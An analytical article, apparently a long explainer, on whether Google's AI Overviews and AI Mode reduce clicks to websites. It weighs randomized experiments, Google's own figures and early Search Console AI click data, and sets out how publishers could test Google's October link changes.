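Google may show AI Overviews mostly on searches where people would click less anyway. This is the main weakness of Law's estimate for Ahrefs, and random assignment removes it. The Pew figures have the same weakness, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which also gives those figures, explicitly warns that observational data can't support causal claims.

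In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, each person was equally likely to be in the group that saw AI overviews or the group that didn't, so anything else that affects clicks, such as a big news story or a new chatbot, would affect both groups. Traffic trends can't isolate the effect of overviews in this way, because the news, search rankings and reading habits also change from one July to the next.

Randomly assigned groups can still differ by chance, but Agarwal and Sen found no significant differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI or earlier browsing. As a more direct check, they compared clicks on searches that produced no overview. The extension had no overview to hide on those searches, so the two groups should have clicked about equally often, and they did, at 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search.

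Between 1 October and 7 November 2024, The Washington Post ran an experiment in its own site search, showing some users an AI answer above the usual results that cited up to five articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) covers 37,561 readers who used the search, of whom 10,922 were in the AI group. The share of readers assigned to that group varied from day to day, which could have skewed the comparison. For example, if the Post had assigned a larger share during the week of the presidential election, the AI group would have had disproportionately many election readers. The researchers adjusted for the week of each reader's first search and for earlier behaviour, and their estimates barely changed.

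The Post's experiment can't settle the argument with Google, though, because even readers who stopped at the AI answer were on the Post's website, which readers who stop at Google's answer never reach.

### Whether readers or publishers lost anything of value

Google argues that AI answers mostly remove visits that people would have abandoned almost at once. Agarwal and Sen tested this claim in their June revision. They found no meaningful difference between the two groups in how often people used the Back button to return to Google, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, or how long they stayed (Southern, 2026, *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*).

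If Google's explanation were right, the difference between the groups should have been large. According to PPC Land, 100 affected searches in the revised data led to 37 clicks with overviews and 62 without. If the extra 25 clicks had all been abandoned visits, they would have made up 40% of the clicks in the group without overviews. A smaller difference could have been missed, especially in time spent on a page, which is hard to measure accurately. But the results don't fit the strong version of Google's argument, that websites lost only worthless visits.

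Users didn't report any benefit from the overviews either. At the end of the two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5 and gave almost identical scores for the quality of information and how easy it was to find. Reid had written in August 2025 that Google's data showed people were "happier with the experience". Both findings could be true if Google measured something narrower, such as satisfaction with a single answer. Someone who saves a few seconds on a recipe conversion may like the overview without rating Google any higher two weeks later.

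Fewer clicks can mean that people got their answer from the results page and left satisfied, which researchers call "good abandonment". Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, a paper mostly by Microsoft staff, warn that clicks alone can't identify a successful search, because a click can also lead to a disappointing page. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people without overviews had to open more pages to end up equally satisfied, which was a little more work for them but benefited the websites they opened.

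Google also says that AI features make people search more. Agarwal and Sen found no significant effect, but their estimate was imprecise. Over the two weeks, people who saw overviews made an average of 98 searches, and people without them made about five fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 22 fewer to 12 more. That range includes a sizeable increase of the kind Google describes. Any extra searches evidently didn't make up for the lost clicks, because people who saw overviews averaged 15.95 clicks in total over the two weeks, while people without them averaged 7.56 more. Two weeks may also be too short for people to change how often they search Google.

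### Searching only in AI Mode

People in Agarwal and Sen's third group clicked through to websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual. The true gap may be larger, because the researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, however many questions it contained.

Satisfaction was also much lower, at 2.9 out of 5. Many people in this group dropped out or installed another extension to get back to ordinary results. Those who stayed probably disliked AI Mode least, so the average participant may have been even less satisfied. But because people chose whether to stay, the groups were no longer random, and Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory.

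Wang's team ran an experiment focused on AI Mode, studying 1,100 people using Google in their everyday browsing. It registered its plans in advance, as Agarwal and Sen had done. According to Dobler (2026), in *Studie: AI Mode senkt die Klickrate um 18,8 Prozentpunkte*, for one week some participants had AI Overviews and AI Mode removed, while others could search only in AI Mode. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, reported that removing the AI features raised the click-through rate (here, the share of searches that led to an outside website) by 8.8 percentage points, and that the AI Mode group's rate was 18.8 points lower.

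Agarwal and Sen reported figures that allow a rough comparison: 60% of searches ended without a click on ordinary Google, 50% with overviews hidden and 70% in AI Mode.

| | Agarwal and Sen | Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 1,065 | 1,100 |
| AI answers removed | +10 points | +8.8 points |
| AI Mode only | −10 points | −18.8 points |
| Satisfaction without AI answers | No measurable change | No improvement or decline in Lazuk's list |
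| Satisfaction in AI Mode | Lower | Lower |

Two teams independently got similar results for removing AI answers, which is reassuring. Their results for AI Mode differ more, and some of the difference could come from dropouts or from how each team counted a search. Lazuk's list gives no margins of error, so the difference could also be partly chance.

People in Wang's AI Mode group had fewer but longer search sessions. They also trusted the results less and felt less in control. Their use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 points. Some complained of trouble reaching specific websites, a problem Google's October test of links to official pages is meant to solve.

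Both teams had participants use AI Mode for every search, even when they only wanted to reach their bank's website. Ordinarily, people can choose AI Mode for the questions that suit it, and it accounted for under 7% of searches in October. People who choose it may well like it more than these participants did, and they might click less if they choose it for questions they want answered immediately.

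### Tests of the links themselves

No published experiment appears to have varied the number, position, labels or previews of links in Google's AI answers and measured the effect on clicks. The closest experiment, described in *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), measured trust. It was a large experiment in which adding reference links made people trust AI search results significantly more, even when the links were wrong or invented. More trust could make people more likely to open the sources, or it could persuade them that they don't need to check.

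Google has reported one test of a link label, saying in May that people were more likely to click links marked as their subscriptions. Budaraju's post didn't include a percentage, the number of participants or a description of the test. As evidence for the hover previews launched the same day, the post offered only the observation that people may hesitate when they don't know where a link leads.

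Even if Google tested the label properly, by showing it to a random half of subscribers, a Boston Globe subscriber who clicked the paper's labelled link might otherwise have clicked an unlabelled one from another paper. The label would then have moved a click to the Globe without increasing total clicks to websites. To rule this out, Google would need to report all clicks to outside sites from both halves.

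One website ran its own test by withdrawing from Google's AI features. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reported in November that the features had sent the site an estimated 21% of its clicks, and that clicks on its ordinary listings may have risen after it withdrew. This comes closer to testing the effect of links than hiding the whole overview does, because Google could still show AI answers without links to the site. But the test covered a single site and had no random assignment, so clicks might have changed for other reasons. It also can't show the effect on clicks overall, since Google may have linked to a competitor instead.

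### Why adding links is a different question

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding an overview at the top of the page raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one lower down made no difference. Position may not explain this, because Google, not the researchers, chose where each overview went, and it may put overviews at the top for the questions they answer best. The result also doesn't show that higher links within an overview get more clicks, since a link's position could matter for different reasons than the overview's position on the page.

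Both experiments compared a page that has an AI answer with a page that doesn't, whereas Google's October changes kept the answer and rearranged its links. In the revised figures, 100 affected searches led to 62 clicks without an overview and 37 with the overviews of early 2026. Nobody has measured the number for an overview with more links placed higher up. It might be higher than 37 if people click links they used to miss, or the same if they click a link in the answer instead of an ordinary result further down. It could also be lower if the extra links make the answer look so well supported that fewer people check it.

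The experiments removed the AI answer and its links together, so they can't show how many of the 25 lost clicks a better link could recover.

A direct test would show everyone the same AI answer and randomly change only the links. Outside researchers could probably do this with an extension like Agarwal and Sen's, such as by hiding the inline links near the top for half the participants, but they would need many more people. In their registration of the study, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), Agarwal and Sen estimated that detecting a change of five percentage points in clicks would take about 125 people per group. Detecting a change one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people, so a one-point change would require roughly 3,100 per group.

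A change of one percentage point is a realistic effect to look for. In Pew's data, people clicked a source inside the overview on only 1% of visits, so even doubling that rate would add about one point, and less if some of the new clicks replaced clicks on ordinary results. Recruiting 6,200 people to install an extension would be expensive for a university. Search companies can run such tests on their own users, and Hwang and colleagues drew on about 4,000 experiments from live search.

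## The first click figures from Search Console

On 1 December 2026 Google began showing website owners how many people click through to their sites from its AI answers. Schwartz had asked for this number in October, and a UK rule required it from 3 December. On some sites the figures go back to early September, so they cover the weeks before and after the October link changes. Within days several people published their own results, which at first seem to conflict.

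### What Google added

Google added clicks to a site from AI features in Google Search, and the resulting click-through rate, to Search Console's generative AI performance report, which had shown only impressions since June. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's help page on both measures. Google also added them to a separate report on AI features in Discover.

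Google also announced query groups, which sort the searches behind a site's AI appearances into topics. It said it couldn't reveal individual searches for privacy reasons, because so many are unique. A gardening site might see that people found it through questions about lawn weeds, but not what they typed.

The other addition, impression share, shows how often a site appears in AI answers on a topic. According to *Search Console AI Clicks* (Sanchez, 2026), it comes in bands of 20 percentage points. If one band runs from 20% to 40%, a site that climbs from 22% to 38% will see no change, while one that moves from 39% to 41% will appear to have made a large gain.

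Clicks and click-through rates began appearing in Search Console for sites worldwide on 1 December. That day, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) described query groups and impression share as still to come. By 2 December, Google's guide for site owners explained how to use both, according to *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* (Schwartz, 2026). Very small sites may see none of these figures. John Mueller of Google said the AI reports appear only where there is enough data to display, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*.

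### How Google counts clicks and impressions

Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) explained in June that a site's ordinary search total already includes AI clicks. A site with 10,000 search clicks and 1,500 AI clicks had 10,000 visits from Google Search, and adding the two numbers would count 1,500 visits twice.

According to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, the chart at the top of the report counts one impression per site for each AI answer, however many of the site's links the answer contains, while the table of pages counts impressions for each page. If an answer about a rail strike links to two articles from the same newspaper and a reader opens one of them, the chart shows one click from one impression, a click-through rate of 100%, while the table shows one click from two impressions, or 50%. If Google adds more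 inline links, a newspaper's click-through rate could rise in the chart and fall in the table, so figures for September and November are comparable only if they come from the same view.

In AI Mode, each follow-up question counts as a new search, according to *Google AI Mode traffic data comes to Search Console* (2025). If someone asks three questions, sees the same newspaper's link each time and opens it after the third, Search Console records three impressions and one click. Only links to outside pages count, so clicking a creator's name to open a Search profile presumably adds nothing to the creator's total.

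These rates are much lower than the ones from experiments. Agarwal and Sen found 37 clicks per 100 searches with an AI Overview, whereas many sites see about one click per 100 impressions in Search Console. The two figures are consistent because one search can show links to a dozen sites, and most people open one or none.

The report breaks its figures down by page, country, date and device, but doesn't separate AI Overviews from AI Mode. The Discover report counts impressions more strictly, including a link only when the reader has scrolled it into view and only once per session, according to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Discover)*.

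### Google's own figures

On the same day, Google said its AI features were "sending billions of clicks to the web every week". Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, had said the same in July, and Search Engine Journal pointed out at the time that the figure came without a baseline, a denominator or a method.

Google also says that Search as a whole sends billions of clicks a day, but "billions" is too vague to give a useful ratio. With two billion AI clicks a week and five billion search clicks a day, AI features would account for about 6% of the total. With six billion AI clicks a week and three billion search clicks a day, they would account for 29%. The word is also too vague to show growth, because Google could have used it in both July and December whether AI clicks had doubled, stayed level or fallen by half.

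Google gave a more specific figure for click-through rates, saying that among sites that get impressions in its AI features every day, "50% see a higher click-through rate from those features than from Search overall". Schwartz wrote that he chuckles at such statements "for some reason". The claim is plausible but much narrower than it sounds.

The figure gives every site equal weight, so a plumber's site with 30 AI clicks a month counts as much as a national newspaper's with 300,000. It also implies that the other half of these sites do the same or worse in AI features. Because it compares two rates from the same period, it can't show how AI answers have changed a site's traffic. Suppose a site used to get 50 clicks from 1,000 impressions. After AI answers arrive, it gets 25 clicks from the same number of impressions, including six from 200 AI impressions. Its AI rate is 3% and its overall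 rate is 2.5%, so it belongs to the half that does better in AI features, even though it has lost half its visitors from Google.

The overall rate is also an awkward benchmark because it may count two links as one impression. If Google's main report counts a site once per search, as the AI chart does, a search that shows the site in both the AI answer and the ordinary list adds only one impression, while clicks on both links count. If 1,000 such searches produce ten clicks on the AI link and ten on the ordinary one, each link has a click rate of 1%, but the overall rate is 2%. For sites that often appear in both places, Google's comparison would therefore make AI features look worse than they are.

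Google's remaining figure, which Sanchez quoted, was that nearly a third of clicks from AI features go to a site the person hadn't visited from Search in the past year. That would matter to publishers who want new readers, but Google gave no equivalent figure for ordinary results, where the share could be just as high. Someone who opens The Guardian's app every morning would also count as new if they hadn't reached the site through Google in that time.

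### The early checks

Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, looked mainly at publishers, who are also the audience for Wilson-Beales's paid newsletter. The typical site got a noticeable minority of its search clicks from AI features, usually at a lower click-through rate than the site had overall. Between the two periods compared, AI impressions rose on every site and click-through rates fell on most. Google's 50% claim wasn't true of most of these sites, but Wilson-Beales said the sites weren't a fair sample of the web and didn't accuse Google of being wrong.

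BlakSheep Creative, the agency where Sanchez works, found the opposite on the sites of five clients, all local service businesses, between 5 September and 4 December. All five sites had a higher click-through rate in AI features than in search overall. A vehicle title service got 1,710 clicks from about 60,500 impressions in AI features, a rate of 2.8% compared with 1.45% overall. AI answers brought about half its clicks from Google. The agency sells SEO and used the article to offer a free "AI Click Check", so it gains if business owners think AI clicks are worth pursuing. The agency also wrote in its summary that AI features did better on "most sites", so it may have seen others where they didn't.

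Search Engine Journal published two comparisons of click-through rates from Google's AI features and from web search. On 1 December, Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reported that the combined rate from AI features across ten sites was less than half the rate from web search. On 7 December, Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages*, reported that AI features had a lower rate than web search across whole sites, but a higher rate on the same pages for every page type except homepages.

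Schwartz also looked at about ten sites in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (2026). Together they had 165 million AI impressions and about 250,000 clicks, a click-through rate of 0.15%. Individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. In *Google's Generative AI Click Reports In GSC* (2026), SEO consultant Marie Haynes used her own data to work out what site owners can do with the reports. The article is useful for learning the tool, but her data can't show much about websites in general.

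| Check | Sites | AI click-through rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson-Beales | Mainly publishers | Usually lower than overall |
| Southern, 1 December | Ten sites combined | Less than half the web rate |
| Southern, 7 December | Comparison by type of page | Lower for whole sites, higher on the same pages except homepages |
| Schwartz | About ten sites combined | 0.15%, higher than overall on some sites and lower on others |
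| Sanchez | Five local service businesses | Higher than overall on all five |

The type of business probably explains much of the disagreement. Someone who reads an AI answer about transferring a vehicle title or cleaning a dustbin may still need a company to do the work, while someone who wants to know why a minister resigned may need only the answer.

A site's click rate in AI features can also look high because its overall rate is low. The portable storage company among BlakSheep's clients had the lowest AI rate of the five, 1.2%, but the biggest advantage over its overall rate, which was 0.25%. Schwartz's own site had a rate of 0.7% in AI features and 0.4% overall, and he called the overall figure "really bad". Sites that appear far down the ordinary results get many impressions but almost no clicks, so an AI link can beat their average without attracting many people.

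Wilson-Beales found that recent articles had higher AI click-through rates than older ones on the two sites where the newsletter compared them. Both sites showed the same pattern in ordinary search, so the result does not by itself show that AI search favours news publishers. In Discover, AI features made up a large part of most publishers' visibility and a much smaller part of their clicks. The AI summaries may have satisfied readers, or Google may have used them for stories that few people would have opened anyway.

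### Why the results can agree

Google counted sites, while Southern's ten-site check combined their clicks and impressions. These methods can give opposite impressions of the same data. Take ten invented sites that all have a click-through rate of 2% in search overall:

| | AI impressions per site | AI click-through rate | AI clicks per site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small sites | 10,000 | 3% | 300 |
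| Five large sites | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 8,000 |

Half the sites do better in AI features than in search overall, as Google says. But together the ten sites got 41,500 clicks from 5,050,000 impressions, a rate of 0.82%. That is less than half of 2%, as in Southern's headline. The large sites supply 99% of the impressions, so they almost entirely determine the combined rate.

One site in Schwartz's sample accounted for 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks, which works out to a click rate of about 0.11%. Without it, the combined rate of the others would be about 0.66%, more than four times the 0.15% he reported. Half the sites had rates above 1%. He also polled SEO specialists on X and LinkedIn, and nearly as many reported a higher click rate in AI features as reported a lower one. His followers aren't a random sample, but a nearly even split is what one would expect if Google's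 claim were true.

Southern's second result needs a different explanation, since AI features did better on most types of page but worse for whole sites. Homepages could explain this, because people who search for a newspaper by name usually click its homepage. Suppose ordinary results show a newspaper's homepage 10,000 times with a 30% click-through rate and its articles 90,000 times with a 1% rate. The site gets 3,900 clicks from 100,000 impressions, or 3.9%. Suppose AI answers show the homepage 1,000 times with a 10% rate and the articles 49,000 times with a 1.5% rate. The site then gets 835 clicks from 50,000 impressions, or about 1.7%. In this example, articles do better in AI answers, but the whole site does worse because AI answers seldom show the page people click most.

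To measure how its journalism performs, a newspaper should therefore leave the homepage out of the comparison. Even then, people may reach the same article through different questions in AI answers and in ordinary search, so a higher click rate in AI answers doesn't show that an AI answer sends the article more readers than a list of links would have.

The falling click rates that Wilson-Beales found are also compatible with more readers. If a site goes from 100,000 AI impressions at 2% to 150,000 at 1.5%, its clicks rise from 2,000 to 2,250. With that increase in impressions, the site would lose AI clicks only if the rate fell below 1.33%. Seer Interactive described a real case in which impressions more than doubled and clicks stayed flat, and advised looking at impressions and clicks separately before calling a lower rate a problem.

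Google's guide tells site owners to study pages with a high click-through rate and apply the lessons elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to find good pages, but the rate is a bad target. The site in the example could get back to 2% by giving up the 50,000 extra appearances, but it would lose 250 readers. In an article listed in SEOFOMO's *The Latest SEO & AI Search Releases, News & Updates* (2026), SEO specialist Mike King warned against making even AI clicks the main measure of success. A publisher gains nothing from more AI clicks if the same readers would otherwise have clicked its ordinary results. If AI clicks rise from 2,000 to 2,250 while clicks on ordinary results fall from 8,000 to 7,700, the site loses 50 visits.

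### How to test the October changes

A test should therefore measure total search clicks. AI clicks are a useful second check on whether any gain came through the AI answers. Site owners should first make sure their AI click data begin before 15 October. Sanchez's figures start on 5 September, almost six weeks before the announcement, which is early enough to compare the four weeks from 17 September to 14 October with the four weeks from 15 October to 11 November.

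Comparing those periods alone would mix the effect of the links with everything else that changed, such as the news. The news carousels offer a way round this, because Google added them in some countries and not in others. A publisher with readers in many countries could compare the change in total search clicks where carousels arrived with the change where they didn't. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. With invented figures:

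| | Clicks before | Clicks after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries that gained carousels | 10,000 | 9,900 | −100 |
| Countries that did not | 10,000 | 9,500 | −500 |

Clicks fell by 500 in the countries without carousels, which is probably what would have happened in the other countries if they had not had carousels either. Clicks there fell by only 100, so the estimated gain from carousels is 400 clicks. A publisher who looked only at the countries with carousels would have concluded that carousels did nothing or did harm. If the two groups start from different totals, the publisher should compare percentage changes.

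The estimate assumes that clicks in both groups of countries would have changed by the same proportion without the carousels. A publisher can check this by running the same comparison on two earlier periods, say August and early September. If the gap between the groups was already growing by 300 or 400 clicks a month, the carousels probably aren't the reason. The publisher can also check pages that a news carousel wouldn't show, such as recipes. If recipe clicks held up equally well in the carousel countries, something else was helping the site there.

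The comparison requires that nothing else affecting clicks changed in only one group. An election or a football tournament in one large country could easily produce a difference of 400. The United States is a particularly poor choice for either group, because clicks to news publishers jumped on Election Day in November.

Even if all this holds, the estimated gain of 400 clicks could be due to chance. If clicks were independent, the estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about 390, so the true gain could be from about 10 to 790. Real clicks come in bursts when a story becomes popular, which makes the margin wider. With ten times as many clicks, the estimated gain would be 4,000 and the margin only about 1,230, so a large publisher, or several publishers together, would have a much better chance of detecting an effect.

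A 4% rise in total clicks is also a lot to hope for. If a newspaper gets 20% of its search clicks from AI features, those clicks would have to grow by a fifth, without reducing clicks from ordinary results, to raise the total by 4%.

The test also covers only the carousels. Google announced the higher inline links and the thumbnails without limiting them to particular countries. If they arrived everywhere at once, any effect would appear in both groups and cancel out. Website owners have no comparable way to test the inline links, the change that search specialists discussed most.

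### What makes the test difficult

The biggest practical obstacle is that Google didn't say which countries received the carousels, or when. A publisher would have to find out by running searches from each country and keeping dated screenshots, and one starting in December would find it hard to do this for October. If half the clicks in the comparison group came from countries mistakenly included there after Google had added carousels, and the carousels had the same effect in those countries, the estimate would fall from 400 to about 200.

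Google's rankings were also unsettled. *Google Volatility X2, Spam Updates, AI Overviews Everywhere* (Schwartz, 2026) reported unusual movement in the search results twice in the last week of October. Google finished a core update, a broad change to how it ranks pages, on 24 November and had already announced another for December. *The Latest in SEO & AI Search Updates* (SEOFOMO, 2026) reported that early analyses of the November update found large changes in visibility, including at well-established sites. The comparison would remove an update's effect if a site's rankings moved equally in every country, but not if they fell in French results and held steady in Spanish ones.

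Google was testing other changes to AI Overviews in the same weeks. In a late October round-up, Schwartz mentions a version without the box of sources on the right of the answer, and buttons that led from AI Overviews to AI Mode. Either could affect how many people reach a publisher's site, and Google doesn't tell site owners which of their readers saw a test.

News publishers have a further problem interpreting AI clicks. An AI Overview can contain a Top Stories box, and Wilson-Beales noted that Google doesn't say in its help pages whether the report counts clicks on the box's headlines. If it does, a publisher might credit its AI citations with clicks that came from Top Stories; otherwise, the box could bring in readers without raising the AI figure. Wilson-Beales suggested choosing ten stories with strong AI click-through rates, searching for their topics while the news is live and saving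 a screenshot of where each link appears. This would show publishers whether the problem applies to them, though not how Google counts the clicks.

Google hadn't added AI clicks and impressions to the Search Console API, which lets other software fetch a site's figures, so a group with 40 sites would have to export 40 reports by hand. The exported files can also be misleading, because they show a zero for any day where Google has no value, while the report itself shows a dash or a similar mark. A publisher whose click data begin on 20 October could see no AI clicks before that date and hundreds after it, and conclude that the new links had worked.
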